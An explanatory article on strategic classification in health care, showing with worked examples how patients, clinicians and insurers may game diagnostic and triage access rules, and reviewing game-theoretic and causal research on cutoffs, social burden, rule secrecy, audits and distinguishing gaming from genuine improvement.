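# Patients who adapt to diagnostic models: strategic behaviour, data shift and causal methods

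## Diagnostic models that decide who gets treatment

In 2017 the bodies that bought health care for North West London planned to pilot Babylon Health's symptom-checker app, which questioned patients by chat and could book them a video consultation with a general practitioner (GP). They dropped the plan after focus groups warned, among other things, that some people might game the symptom checker to get an appointment, according to Pulse's *Babylon GP appointment app raises fears of patients ‘gaming’ system*. The warning was a prediction, since no pilot had begun, according to the health-service trade journal HSJ.

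A diagnostic model estimates, from information about a person, how likely that person is to have a disease. A triage model estimates how urgently the person needs care, and of what kind. Once a service uses such a model to allocate appointments, drugs or places in a queue, patients have a reason to change the information that goes into it. Computer scientists and economists call the general problem strategic classification. They study how people spend effort or money to change the features a classifier uses, so as to get a better decision. Their usual examples are loans, university admissions and hiring. The problem is more complicated in medicine because some of the things people do to satisfy a rule also make them healthier.

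In England, these models are becoming a common way for patients to enter the health service. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, from July 2026, describes a triage tool in the NHS App that questions patients and directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care. The tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028. Smart Triage, a commercial tool, already serves more than 200 GP practices and networks with about three million patients, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. There is less evidence on the tools' effects. The Sussex practice that tried the NHS tool had 29% fewer people queuing on the phone, but Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points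 out that NHS England has not published how many patients used it, or whether demand had just moved from the phone to the app.

### Features, scores and cutoffs

A model's inputs, such as symptom answers, age, weight and diagnosis codes, are called features. They are reported features because the model receives only what somebody has typed, measured or coded, which may differ from the person's true state. The model combines them into a score, often a probability. In a simple model, each answer adds or subtracts points, and a formula fitted to past patients converts the total into a probability of disease, such as 30%.

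An access rule combines a model with a cutoff to decide who receives a treatment, appointment or benefit. The model gives each person a score, and those who score above the cutoff receive it. Some access rules are applied automatically. GP Triage's *Service Definition* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, describes a system that asks follow-up questions, decides how urgent a request is and where it should go, and sometimes books the appointment. Other tools pass the patient's answers to a clinician, who sets the priority, so a patient who wants to change the outcome has to persuade the clinician as well as influence the model's output.

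Choosing a cutoff involves a trade-off between sensitivity, the share of ill people whom the rule accepts, and positive predictive value, the share of accepted people who are ill. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a same-day appointment and 100 of them have an illness that needs one. If the rule accepts 80 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 who could have waited, its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 80 out of 170, or 47%. A lower cutoff might accept 95 of the ill people and 270 of the others, which would raise sensitivity to 95% but reduce positive predictive value to 26%. That may be acceptable to a service with plenty of appointments, but not to one with 170 slots, because the lower cutoff would require 365.

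### Who adapts, and in which direction

Most of the theory is about patients who adapt, but clinicians, insurers and hospitals can adapt too. Patients do not write most of what is in their medical records. A clinician who thinks the rule is wrong about a patient can choose a more serious description or a different diagnosis code on the patient's behalf, perhaps without telling them. Insurers and hospitals usually adapt for money. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover Medicare enrollees, and pays more for enrollees whom a model rates as sicker. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an insurer can respond, either of which the patient may know nothing about. The insurer can treat high-risk people early and so lower the cost of their care, or it can add diagnosis codes that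 make them look sicker than they are.

Gaming means changing reported features without changing the underlying health state. The term describes an effect and implies no blame. It covers false answers, but also actions such as drinking two litres of water before a weigh-in, which raises the patient's measured weight without changing their health. (Zapzalka and colleagues use the narrower term "misreporting" for false reports alone.) Improvement means changing a feature in a way that also changes the underlying health state. If a surgical service accepts only people below a certain weight, a patient who loses weight by dieting has improved, while one who under-reports their weight by ten kilos has gamed, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. Improvement can also end a patient's access to treatment. If a drug is reserved for people above a weight limit, someone who loses enough weight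 by other means no longer qualifies for it.

People exaggerate symptoms to get care, but they may also understate them to avoid unwanted care, such as a hospital admission, or a diagnosis that could make them lose their driving licence. As in the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the effect of gaming depends heavily on who does it.

| Behaviour | Ill people accepted | Others accepted | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
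|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports truthfully | 80 | 90 | 80% | 47% |
| 100 people who could wait exaggerate | 80 | 190 | 80% | 30% |
| The 20 ill people below the cutoff exaggerate | 100 | 90 | 100% | 53% |
| 20 ill people above the cutoff understate | 60 | 90 | 60% | 40% |

When people who could have waited exaggerate, sensitivity stays the same, but the clinic may see fewer ill people because it has only 170 appointments. If 270 people qualify and the clinic picks among them at random, it sees about 50 ill people instead of 80. When ill people whom the model had underrated exaggerate, both sensitivity and the number of ill people seen go up. Because gaming can help or harm, the number of people who game a rule is not enough to tell whether the rule now works worse.

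### Two ways for the data to shift

The people who built the model fitted it to data from before anyone had a reason to adapt. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. Statisticians write the joint distribution of features $x$ and disease $y$ as a product,

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

and either factor can move. $P(x)$ describes who appears: how many patients are old, how many report chest pain. $P(y \mid x)$ describes what the features mean: the chance of disease in a person who reports them. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, call a change in the first factor alone covariate shift, as when a model built on younger patients meets an older population. A change in the second alone is concept shift, as when a revised treatment protocol changes which patients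 go on to do badly.

An ageing population and patients who change their answers can look the same to a clinic. Suppose the number of people with high-scoring answers rises from 170 to 270. If the neighbourhood has aged and the answers are still as predictive of illness, 47% of the 270 are ill, about 127 people, and the clinic needs more appointments. If instead 100 people who could have waited have changed their answers, 80 of the 270 are ill, as before, and the model's probabilities are now wrong for everybody above the cutoff, including those who told the truth. In this second case both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ have changed, because more people report the symptoms and a smaller share of them are ill. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that this happens in general when changing a feature doesn't affect the outcome. When the features are themselves causes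 of the outcome, and the unmeasured causes are independent of them, only $P(x)$ shifts. For example, a person who really lowers their blood pressure comes to share the risk of people with lower blood pressure.

Symptoms, though, are mostly effects of disease rather than causes, so it helps to factor the distribution the other way, as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. In the example, gaming did not change $P(y)$, since 100 people in 1,000 are ill throughout. It changed how people who are not ill present themselves, raising the share of them with high-scoring answers from 90 in 900 (10%) to 190 in 900 (21%).

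The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. Butler and colleagues begin with an invented case in which a model that predicts sepsis fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data look different and reweight the training data to match, which is the standard remedy for covariate shift, but this barely helps. The hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have recalibrated the measurements. In their more everyday example, developers train a model on body mass index measured in a clinic, and a service then runs it on body mass index reported by patients. Self-reports are less accurate even when patients have no incentive to lie, and patients do have one when their answer affects whether they get a drug. Butler and colleagues write that most shifts in health care change several parts of the distribution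 at once. A service whose model is failing should therefore not expect gaming to explain the whole failure.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

A shift in the data does not by itself show whether anyone was better or worse off. That is a causal question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal questions, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining.

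*From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) uses one hypothetical drug to illustrate all of them. Scaled to 1,000 patients, the example has 250 with pneumonia and 750 without. Doctors give the drug to 600 of the patients without pneumonia and, perversely, to none of those with it.

- *Observation* asks what the records show. Of the 600 patients who took the drug, 240 recovered. Of the 400 who did not, 160 recovered. Both rates are 40%, and the drug looks useless.
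- *Intervention* asks what would happen if somebody set the treatment. Give the drug to all 1,000 and 450 recover; give it to nobody and 400 do. The drug works. The records hid this because the patients it could help were exactly the ones who went without.
- A *counterfactual* asks what would have happened to particular people had things gone differently. Of the 240 patients who went untreated and died, 150 would have lived with the drug, or 62.5%.

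A randomised trial is enough to answer the interventional question but not the counterfactual one. In a trial among the pneumonia patients, 60% would recover with the drug and 40% without it. These averages would be the same whether the drug saved one patient in five and harmed nobody, or saved the 150 pneumonia patients who died and killed the 100 who recovered without it. The equations behind the example imply the second case.

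An ordinary diagnostic model is observational, because it captures associations in past records. Putting an access rule into use is an intervention, and whether a particular patient got an appointment only because of a false answer is a counterfactual question.

### Average effects and effects for a group

The gap between 450 and 400 recoveries, five percentage points, is the average treatment effect: the difference in average outcome between treating everyone and treating no one. Clinical trials usually report this quantity, as *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024) notes. To decide who should get a scarce drug, a service needs something finer. Write $Y^1$ for a patient's outcome with the treatment and $Y^0$ for the outcome without it. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is

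$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y^1 - Y^0 \mid X = x\,],$$

the average benefit of the treatment among people with characteristics $x$. In the pneumonia example it is 20 points for patients with pneumonia and zero for the rest. It remains an average over a group. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, stress that nobody ever observes both outcomes for one patient, so nobody can simply read off the effect for an individual.

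A patient's risk of dying without treatment can be unrelated to how much the treatment would help. Without the drug, 60% of patients die, whether or not they have pneumonia. A model that predicted death in untreated patients, however accurately, would give all 1,000 the same score and would not help identify the 250 who stand to benefit. Many access rules rank people by risk on the assumption that the sickest benefit most, which is often but not always true.

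Gutman and colleagues list the further assumptions needed to estimate a CATE from records. First, patients of every type must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. The pneumonia records violate this assumption because no pneumonia patient took the drug, and more records of the same kind would not help. Second, there must be no unmeasured factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome, which no test on the data can confirm. Third, one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, which is doubtful wherever people compete for a fixed number of appointments.

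Gaming creates a separate problem, even for a service that knows every CATE exactly. The textbook policy is to treat everyone whose CATE is not negative. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) studies this policy when people can change the features that determine their eligibility but not how much the treatment would help them. For example, a patient without pneumonia who reports its symptoms may get the drug but will not benefit from it.

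### What each kind of evidence can answer

Game theory can predict who will change a feature, assuming that people know the rule and that the change takes a given amount of effort or money. Causal models can also predict how those changes affect the data and people's health. Neither establishes that patients behave this way. Experiments with volunteers who face a known algorithm test whether real people find the change that benefits them and make it, but the researchers choose the stakes.

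Evidence from actual services is patchier. Usage logs record what people typed into a triage tool, including second attempts with different answers, but seldom what was really wrong with them. Interviews can reveal people's motives, but only if they are willing to discuss them. Test purchases, in which a researcher poses as a customer, can show that a healthy person can obtain a restricted drug, but not how many healthy people try. Surveys can estimate that number to the extent that respondents are candid. Judging whether a model did any good overall requires an estimate of its deployment effect, the difference between what happens with the model in use and what would have happened without it. Estimating this effect requires a comparison group, preferably a randomised one.

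Payment records cover far more people than any of these, and they allow a comparison between places where a more serious diagnosis code earns money and places where it does not. But they mainly describe the behaviour of clinicians and insurers. An insurer makes the same coding choice for many enrollees and is paid for each, whereas a patient may face an access rule only once, while unwell, with little idea of where the cutoff lies. How much insurers game their codes is therefore weak evidence about how often patients exaggerate.

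## The game between a decision rule and the patients it judges

The standard theory of gaming assumes that people know an access rule exactly and can work out whether satisfying it is worth the trouble. Few patients fit that description, but the assumption lets a designer calculate who will change their answers. Researchers have since relaxed this and the model's other assumptions to find out which conclusions still hold.

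### The model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the version of this game that most later work builds on. Its opening example is a school that predicts a child's success from the number of books in the home, because the two are correlated. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

The game has two players. The "Jury" designs and publishes a rule. The "Contestant", who represents everyone subject to the rule, sees it and then decides whether to change each person's features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. In a health service, the Jury is whoever sets the access rule.

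Write $x$ for a person's true features, $x'$ for the features they report, and $f(x')$ for the decision, which is 1 for treatment and 0 for refusal. The manipulation cost $c(x, x')$ is the effort, money, risk or discomfort of reporting $x'$ when the truth is $x$. A person's best response is the report that gives the most benefit after subtracting its cost:

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\,[\,f(x') - c(x, x')\,].$$

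Somebody whom the rule already accepts changes nothing. Neither does somebody for whom the cheapest acceptable report would cost more than the treatment is worth. (Hardt and colleagues count refusal as −1, so their Contestant will pay up to 2. Many later papers use 0 and 1, as here.)

The designer's payoff is the probability of a correct decision after everybody has responded,

$$\Pr[\,h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\,],$$

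where $h(x)$ is the correct decision given the person's original features. The designer therefore wants a rule that works on the answers people will give once they know it, which may not be the rule that best fits past records.

This model makes four large assumptions: people know the rule, the designer knows how much of a burden each change would be for them, they respond rationally, and the correct decision stays the same whatever they report. The last is false if they have really changed their health. Podimata (2025) surveys the field in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* and finds that the vast majority of papers still assume people make their best response to the rule. Much of the work is mathematical. Researchers who use real data on loans, credit scores or spam usually simulate the gaming, so their results describe what perfectly rational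 people would do, not what patients do.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a treatment, of whom 200 are ill and 800 are healthy. A questionnaire gives each of them a symptom score out of 10, and the service treats anybody who scores at least 6. Honest answers would produce these scores:

| True score | Ill people | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0 | 600 |
| 4 or 5 | 20 (all score 5) | 160 |
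| 6 | 40 | 20 |
| 7 | 50 | 15 |
| 8 or more | 90 | 5 |

If everybody is honest, the service treats 220 people, of whom 180 (82%) are ill. It makes 60 mistakes, refusing 20 ill people and treating 40 healthy ones.

Suppose treatment is worth 1 to each person, ill or healthy, and each point they add to their score reduces their net benefit by 0.4. Adding two points still leaves a gain of 0.2, but adding three leaves a loss of 0.2. So people with a true score of 4 or 5 will exaggerate until they reach 6, and nobody else has a reason to. These 180 people are the manipulation band, meaning those who don't qualify on their true features but gain by changing their answers enough to be treated. When they all exaggerate, the service treats 400 people, only half of whom are ill.

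A designer who anticipates this can raise the cutoff to 8. Only people with a true score of at least 6 can then reach it, and they are the same 220 people the original rule would have treated if everybody had been honest. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which the designer accepts exactly the people with a true score of 50 or more, as intended, by publishing a cutoff of 52.

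The repair works only if everyone games the rule. At a cutoff of 8, the 90 ill people with a true score of 6 or 7 get treatment only if they exaggerate.

| Cutoff | Behaviour | Ill people treated | Healthy people treated | Share of treated who are ill | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All honest | 180 | 40 | 82% | 60 |
| 6 | All in the band game | 200 | 200 | 50% | 200 |
| 8 | All in the band game | 180 | 40 | 82% | 60 |
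| 8 | All honest | 90 | 5 | 95% | 115 |

In the last row, the service has refused 110 of the 200 ill applicants. The result might still look like a success if the service checks only whether the people it treats are ill, because 95% of them are, the highest share in the table.

In practice, only some people will game. If a share $g$ of the manipulation band exaggerates, and ill and healthy people are equally likely to do so, a cutoff of 6 produces $60 + 140g$ mistakes and a cutoff of 8 produces $115 - 55g$. The higher cutoff is better only when $g$ is above about 28%. If only the healthy people in the band exaggerate, that threshold rises to 44%. A service would therefore need some estimate of how many people game, and who they are, before raising the cutoff.

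A service would also need to decide which mistakes are worse, because the designer's payoff in the model treats them all alike. When everybody games, raising the cutoff from 6 to 8 avoids treating 160 healthy people but refuses 20 ill people who would otherwise have been treated. A service that thinks refusing an ill person is more than eight times as bad as treating a healthy one should leave the cutoff at 6, provided it can treat 400 people.

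### When the designer misjudges costs or behaviour

The cutoff of 8 also depends on the designer knowing that a point costs 0.4. If it really costs 0.6, people will add only one point, and the service treats 140 ill people instead of 180. Podimata's survey describes a result by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) that a designer who plans for a single cost has no useful guarantee of accuracy unless that cost is exactly right. They recommend planning for a range of possible costs and choosing the rule whose worst case is least bad.

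People may also respond imperfectly. Podimata reports that Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021) found standard methods brittle when people do not follow the best-response formula exactly. Other researchers covered in the survey model people who misjudge which features matter. Some of these people overshoot the cutoff and make changes they didn't need, while others fall short.

Hardt and colleagues tested whether their method tolerates errors of this kind. They used data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and roughly estimated what it would cost a spammer to change each feature. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were substantially wrong. The researchers could base a spammer's costs on the revenue lost by removing a link, but a patient's reluctance to lie to a doctor is much harder to quantify.

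Even with the right costs, the best rule may be hard to compute. With a single score, the designer only has to add two points to the cutoff. With many features, the difficulty depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient and nearly optimal method for separable costs, which have the form

$$c(x, x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}.$$

Here the cost of a change is a value that depends only on the report minus a value that depends only on the starting point. A fixed cost per symptom point fits this form. The form does not fit if, say, people find it easier to exaggerate the complaint they have than to invent another one. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding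 a locally optimal rule, one that small changes cannot improve, is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a large class of local-search problems with no known efficient general method.

### Who pays for a higher cutoff

In the example, a cutoff of 8 when everyone games the rule treats exactly the same people as a cutoff of 6 when everyone is honest. The designer scores the two situations equally, even though 90 ill people have to exaggerate to get the treatment they need when the cutoff is 8.

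Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with what they call social burden: the average cost that people who deserve a positive decision would have to pay to be sure of getting one. For a treatment, that is

$$B(f) = E\!\left[\min_{x' :\, f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; \text{ill}\right].$$

At a cutoff of 6, the only ill people who need extra points are the 20 who score 5. They need one point each, at 0.4, so the average over all 200 ill people is 0.04. At a cutoff of 7 the social burden is 0.16. At 8 it is 0.38, more than a third of the value of the treatment. (The measure counts the full cost of acceptance even for somebody who would give up. The 20 people who score 5 would need three points to reach 8, at a cost of 1.2, and would not bother.)

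With universal gaming at a cutoff of 6, ill people spend 8 units in total and healthy people spend between 64 and 128, depending on how many start from 4 rather than 5. At a cutoff of 8, ill people spend 52 and healthy people spend 22. The higher cutoff discourages most of the healthy gamers but makes ill people exaggerate more.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally under certain conditions. Making yourself look more likely to deserve acceptance must take effort, and more of it the further you go, while looking less likely must take none. That is plausible for answers on a form, but less so for a measured weight. Under these conditions, any rule that is more accurate than the naive one, which ignores gaming, also has a higher social burden. The most accurate cutoff has the highest burden of any that a sensible designer would consider.

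They conclude that institutions should often choose something between the two extremes. Their closest example to medicine is an aid organisation that allocates help after a disaster. The people who need help find it hardest to prove, which is a reason for a low cutoff, but supplies are limited and every successful gamer uses some up. They also suggest raising a cutoff gradually, because people take time to learn how a new rule works. In the 1,000-applicant example, jumping to a cutoff of 8 while everybody is still honest would refuse 110 of the 200 ill people to prevent gaming that has not started.

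### When gaming is easier for some people

Exaggerating two symptoms may be easy for a fluent speaker who has read about the questionnaire but difficult for somebody filling it in through an interpreter. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a rule that must apply the same standard to two groups that differ in this way.

The 1,000 applicants can be split into two groups of 500 with the same distributions of illness and true scores. Members of group A pay 0.4 a point, as before, and can add two points, while members of group B pay 0.6 and can add only one. If everyone who can benefit from gaming does so, a cutoff of 8 treats 90 of the 100 ill people in group A but only 70 of the 100 in group B. The 20 additional ill people missed in group B have a true score of 6, and would have been treated under a cutoff of 6 if nobody gamed. Lowering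 the cutoff from 8 to 7 would include them, but it would also admit everyone in group A with a true score of 5, including the healthy ones.

Hu and colleagues prove that any reasonable cutoff, compared with a perfect decision on true features, errs only by accepting unqualified people from the group with low costs or rejecting qualified people from the group with high costs. Changing the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Even a designer who knows both groups' costs fully can't avoid this, because the same rule has to apply to both groups.

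Raising the cutoff also widens the gap in burden between the groups. At a cutoff of 6, the social burden is 0.04 for group A and 0.06 for group B, and at 8 it is 0.38 and 0.57. Milli and colleagues show that the gap can also widen when costs are equal but deserving people in one group start with lower scores. In their data on 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Using an assumed rather than measured cost for each point of credit score, they found that the gap in burden grew as the cutoff rose.

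Subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave everybody worse off except the designer. Hu and colleagues find cases of this when a designer pays part of the manipulation costs of the disadvantaged group, B. In one case, where features run from 0 to 1, the designer starts with a cutoff of about 0.40, which classifies group B perfectly. The designer then pays 44% of group B's costs and raises the cutoff to about 0.55. Some qualified members of group B can no longer reach the cutoff. Those who still reach it pay more than before, because the subsidy doesn't cover the extra cost of meeting the higher cutoff. Group A has to meet the higher cutoff without a subsidy. The harm comes from raising the cutoff, so a service that paid advisers to help patients with its questionnaire could avoid it by leaving the cutoff unchanged.

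### Hiding the rule

Hardt and colleagues thought that keeping a rule secret to prevent gaming was "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. For example, patients who can fill in a triage form more than once can learn something about its rule from each result.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when people have only an estimate of the rule. They define the price of opacity as the designer's error rate when people respond to their estimate, minus the error rate when they respond to the actual rule. If the price is positive, keeping the rule secret increases the designer's error rate.

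The price of opacity can be positive or negative, as the example of the 1,000 applicants shows. Suppose the service expects gaming and secretly uses a cutoff of 8, but patients believe it is 6. Those with a true score of 6 or 7 see no need to exaggerate, so the service refuses all 125 of them, 90 ill and 35 healthy. Its error rate is 11.5%, compared with 6% if patients had known the cutoff, so the price of opacity is 5.5 percentage points. Now suppose the service uses a cutoff of 6 and patients believe it is 9. Those with a true score of 4 or 5 think they have no chance and answer honestly. The error rate is 6%, compared with 20% if patients had known the cutoff, so the price is minus 14 points.

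In both cases, secrecy only turned acceptances into rejections. Ghalme and colleagues prove that in their model it can never do the reverse. Secrecy therefore helps the designer if most of the people it excludes are undeserving, and hurts if most are deserving. The designer can't easily tell which to expect, because hiding the rule also makes people's responses harder to predict.

Ghalme and colleagues then simulated secrecy with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lender. Each simulated applicant inferred the rule from a sample of other people's decisions and changed their features to suit it. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and still about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With small samples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom an open rule would have accepted. Prosper's data also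 include a social network, which the researchers used to simulate what individual users could learn from their contacts. One user would have got a loan by reporting the truth, but nearly all of that user's contacts had been turned down, so the user misjudged the rule, changed the application to suit it, and lost the loan.

For this reason, groups can form different ideas of the same rule. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) model people who learn only from members of their own group. They ask how much accuracy a designer gives up by offering both groups similar incentives to make worthwhile changes. In their simulations, the loss was greatest when the groups already differed most in the features the designer wanted people to improve.

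Hiding a rule that changes over time can also lead to more mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who cannot see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as university applicants may know last year's cutoff. These people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. The designer can then make $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many mistakes as with an open rule, or 10 times as many if $\gamma$ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is the number of different true states that people can make look the same, which is three in the symptom example because people with true scores of 6, 7 and 8 can all report an 8. These are worst-case results for designers who do not randomise, so they show that secrecy can greatly increase mistakes, but not that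 it usually will.

A service can also reveal part of the rule. Ghalme and colleagues compare publishing the rule with keeping it secret, whereas Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, let the designer announce a set of possible rules and privately use one of them. They assume that people are cautious and will change their features only if the change guarantees acceptance under every rule in the set.

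Suppose the service says that its cutoff is somewhere between 6 and 8, and uses 6. People with a true score of 4 or 5 cannot reach 8, so they don't try. Everybody with a true score of at least 6 gets in, even if they answer honestly. This looks better than an open cutoff of 8, which would refuse 90 honest ill people. But cautious patients with a true score of 6 or 7 will exaggerate to be safe, so the social burden is still 0.38. The approach also fails if people with a true score of 5 exaggerate in the hope that the cutoff is 6, which seems likely when exaggerating has little downside and being refused does serious harm.

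Hikri and Rosenfeld find that the best amount of ambiguity is generally somewhere between none and the maximum. For a given rule, a wider set of possibilities can only increase the burden. But a designer who is free to be vaguer may choose a different rule, which can reduce the burden. Podimata notes that researchers have proposed several models of partly informed people and that none has become standard. The case for or against secrecy still depends on which model a designer believes.

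### Checking the answers

In the model so far, the designer can only choose the rule. A health service can also check what patients tell it, for example by weighing them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to the model. The cost of gaming then includes the chance of detection multiplied by what a person loses when caught.

With the cutoff back at 6, people who need two points gain 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 by exaggerating, and people who need one point gain 0.6. If getting caught means only losing the treatment, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter the first group, and a 60% chance is enough to deter the second. An extra penalty as large as the value of the treatment would halve both percentages. Honest patients with a true score of 6 or 7 keep their treatment, which they would lose under a higher cutoff.

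The checks sometimes flag honest people by mistake, though. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that total welfare is highest when checking is just strict enough to deter gaming, and falls if checking is any stricter. They also find that a designer who does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, because checks cost money, while someone concerned with everyone's welfare prefers more checks and milder penalties. This difference matters in medicine, where the penalty for suspected exaggeration could be refusing care to someone who is ill.

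### Who applies at all

All of these models start with a fixed set of applicants, but a rule may also affect who applies. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies people who cannot change their features and decide only whether to take part. In its main example, an employer screens applicants with a model, and those who pass take an accurate but costly test, such as a trial period. A medical equivalent would be a questionnaire that selects people for an unpleasant diagnostic procedure, whose result determines who gets treatment.

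Applicants don't know whether they will pass the screening or whether they are qualified, but they do know the published positive predictive value for their group, which is the share of those who passed who turned out to be qualified. Horowitz and colleagues show that it is rational to apply when this share is at least as large as the cost of the test, measured as a fraction of the benefit. If the procedure costs a patient 0.7 of what the treatment is worth, applying is worthwhile at a published value of 82%. If gaming by other people lowers that value to 50%, the same patient won't apply, whether or not they are ill.

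A designer who includes group membership in the model can therefore lower the published figure for a chosen group until its members stop applying. The designer can also do this unintentionally. Horowitz and colleagues prove that when the cost of the test exceeds the share of qualified people in every group, a designer who simply maximises accuracy among applicants will end up with applicants only from the group that is easiest to classify.

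Horowitz and colleagues simulated these choices with a widely used dataset on adults' incomes, divided by race into four groups, and a test cost of 0.7. With ordinary training, an average of 3.0 groups applied, and the model was 85.2% accurate among applicants. With training that anticipated people's decisions to apply, accuracy rose to 91.1%, but an average of only 1.1 groups applied. The researchers propose requiring the model to accept the same share of every group, which stops the designer from singling groups out and allows a subsidy to bring a particular group back. The requirement alone did not widen participation in the same simulation, where an average of only 0.6 groups applied. A service that measured accuracy only among its applicants could mistake a fall in participation for a better model, because ill people who never apply do not appear in its figures.

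## Faking symptoms versus improving health: causal models of the shift

The standard model treats every change in a patient's features as gaming. That is reasonable when someone exaggerates a cough, but not when someone lowers their blood pressure, which also lowers their risk of a stroke. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to know which features cause the outcome, and they usually can't learn that from past records alone.

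### Changing a cause and changing an effect

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. High blood pressure can cause a stroke, so an arrow runs from blood pressure to stroke. Pneumonia makes people cough, so an arrow runs from pneumonia to the cough, and another from the cough to the answer a patient gives on a form. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and unmeasured factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. The only other variables this can affect are those reached by following the arrows forwards from that variable.

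Suppose a person with normal blood pressure and no other problems has a 4% risk of a stroke in the next ten years, and high blood pressure adds 4 percentage points. Bringing high blood pressure down to normal then lowers the risk from 8% to 4%. Falsely reporting a cough, however, does not change a patient's chance of having pneumonia, and cough medicine may stop a real cough without curing the pneumonia. Blood pressure and cough are both useful for prediction, and a model fitted to records uses them in the same way.

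Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this distinction into a definition. They compare the outcome after people have responded to a rule $f$, written here as $Y^f$, with the outcome $Y$ if they had not responded:

$$I(f) = E[\,Y^f - Y\,].$$

Higher values of $Y$ are better. If $I(f)$ is positive, the definition classes the rule as rewarding improvement, and otherwise as rewarding gaming. $I(f)$ is an average treatment effect, where the treatment is exposure to the rule, so it can be positive even when many people fake their answers. The definition also groups rules that make people sicker with rules that leave their health unchanged. If a service offered a weight-loss drug only above a certain weight, and people just below the limit put on weight to qualify, $I(f)$ would be negative although nobody had faked anything.

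A designer can't find the sign of $I(f)$ just by checking whether the rule uses causes. Miller and colleagues give an example with a cause $X$, an outcome $Y$ that depends on $X$, and a feature $Z$ that depends on $Y$. In a medical version, $X$ is exercise, $Y$ is fitness, and $Z$ is the distance a patient covers in a walking test before surgery. The rule uses only the distance. Patients can increase it by learning to pace themselves, which does nothing for their fitness, but they may find pacing easier to learn if they also exercise. The cost of changing exercise by $a_x$ and distance by $a_z$ is

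$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_{11}a_x^2 + 2C_{12}a_xa_z + C_{22}a_z^2\right),$$

with $C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2 = 1$. The best response changes exercise by $-C_{12}$. If $C_{11}$ is 1.25, $C_{22}$ is 1 and $C_{12}$ is −0.5, exercise and therefore fitness rise by 0.5, although the rule does not use exercise at all. If $C_{12}$ is +0.5, because practising for the test leaves less time for exercise, fitness falls by 0.5.

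Sometimes a feature has no single causal label. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, a 2024 paper, argues that people often change an observed feature by changing something unobserved, which may or may not affect the outcome. For example, patients can lower their blood pressure reading by taking up exercise or by sitting quietly for ten minutes beforehand, but only the exercise lowers their risk of a stroke. A careful causal graph would separate the reading from the underlying blood pressure, but the diagnostic model would still receive only the reading.

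### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that reward improvement must have solved a problem in causal inference. A procedure for designing such rules would take data on some features and an outcome, along with how hard each feature is to change. It would then return a rule with a positive $I(f)$ or report that none exists.

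Suppose this procedure is given records of coughs and pneumonia, but not which causes which. The desired outcome is freedom from pneumonia, and the setup allows people to change only their coughs. The procedure will find no rule that works, because changing a cough does not affect pneumonia. If coughs caused pneumonia, it would find one. The result therefore shows the direction of the arrow between the two, and running the procedure once for each pair of directly linked variables shows the direction of every arrow in the graph. Observational data generally can't determine these directions, so the procedure must have used causal knowledge from another source.

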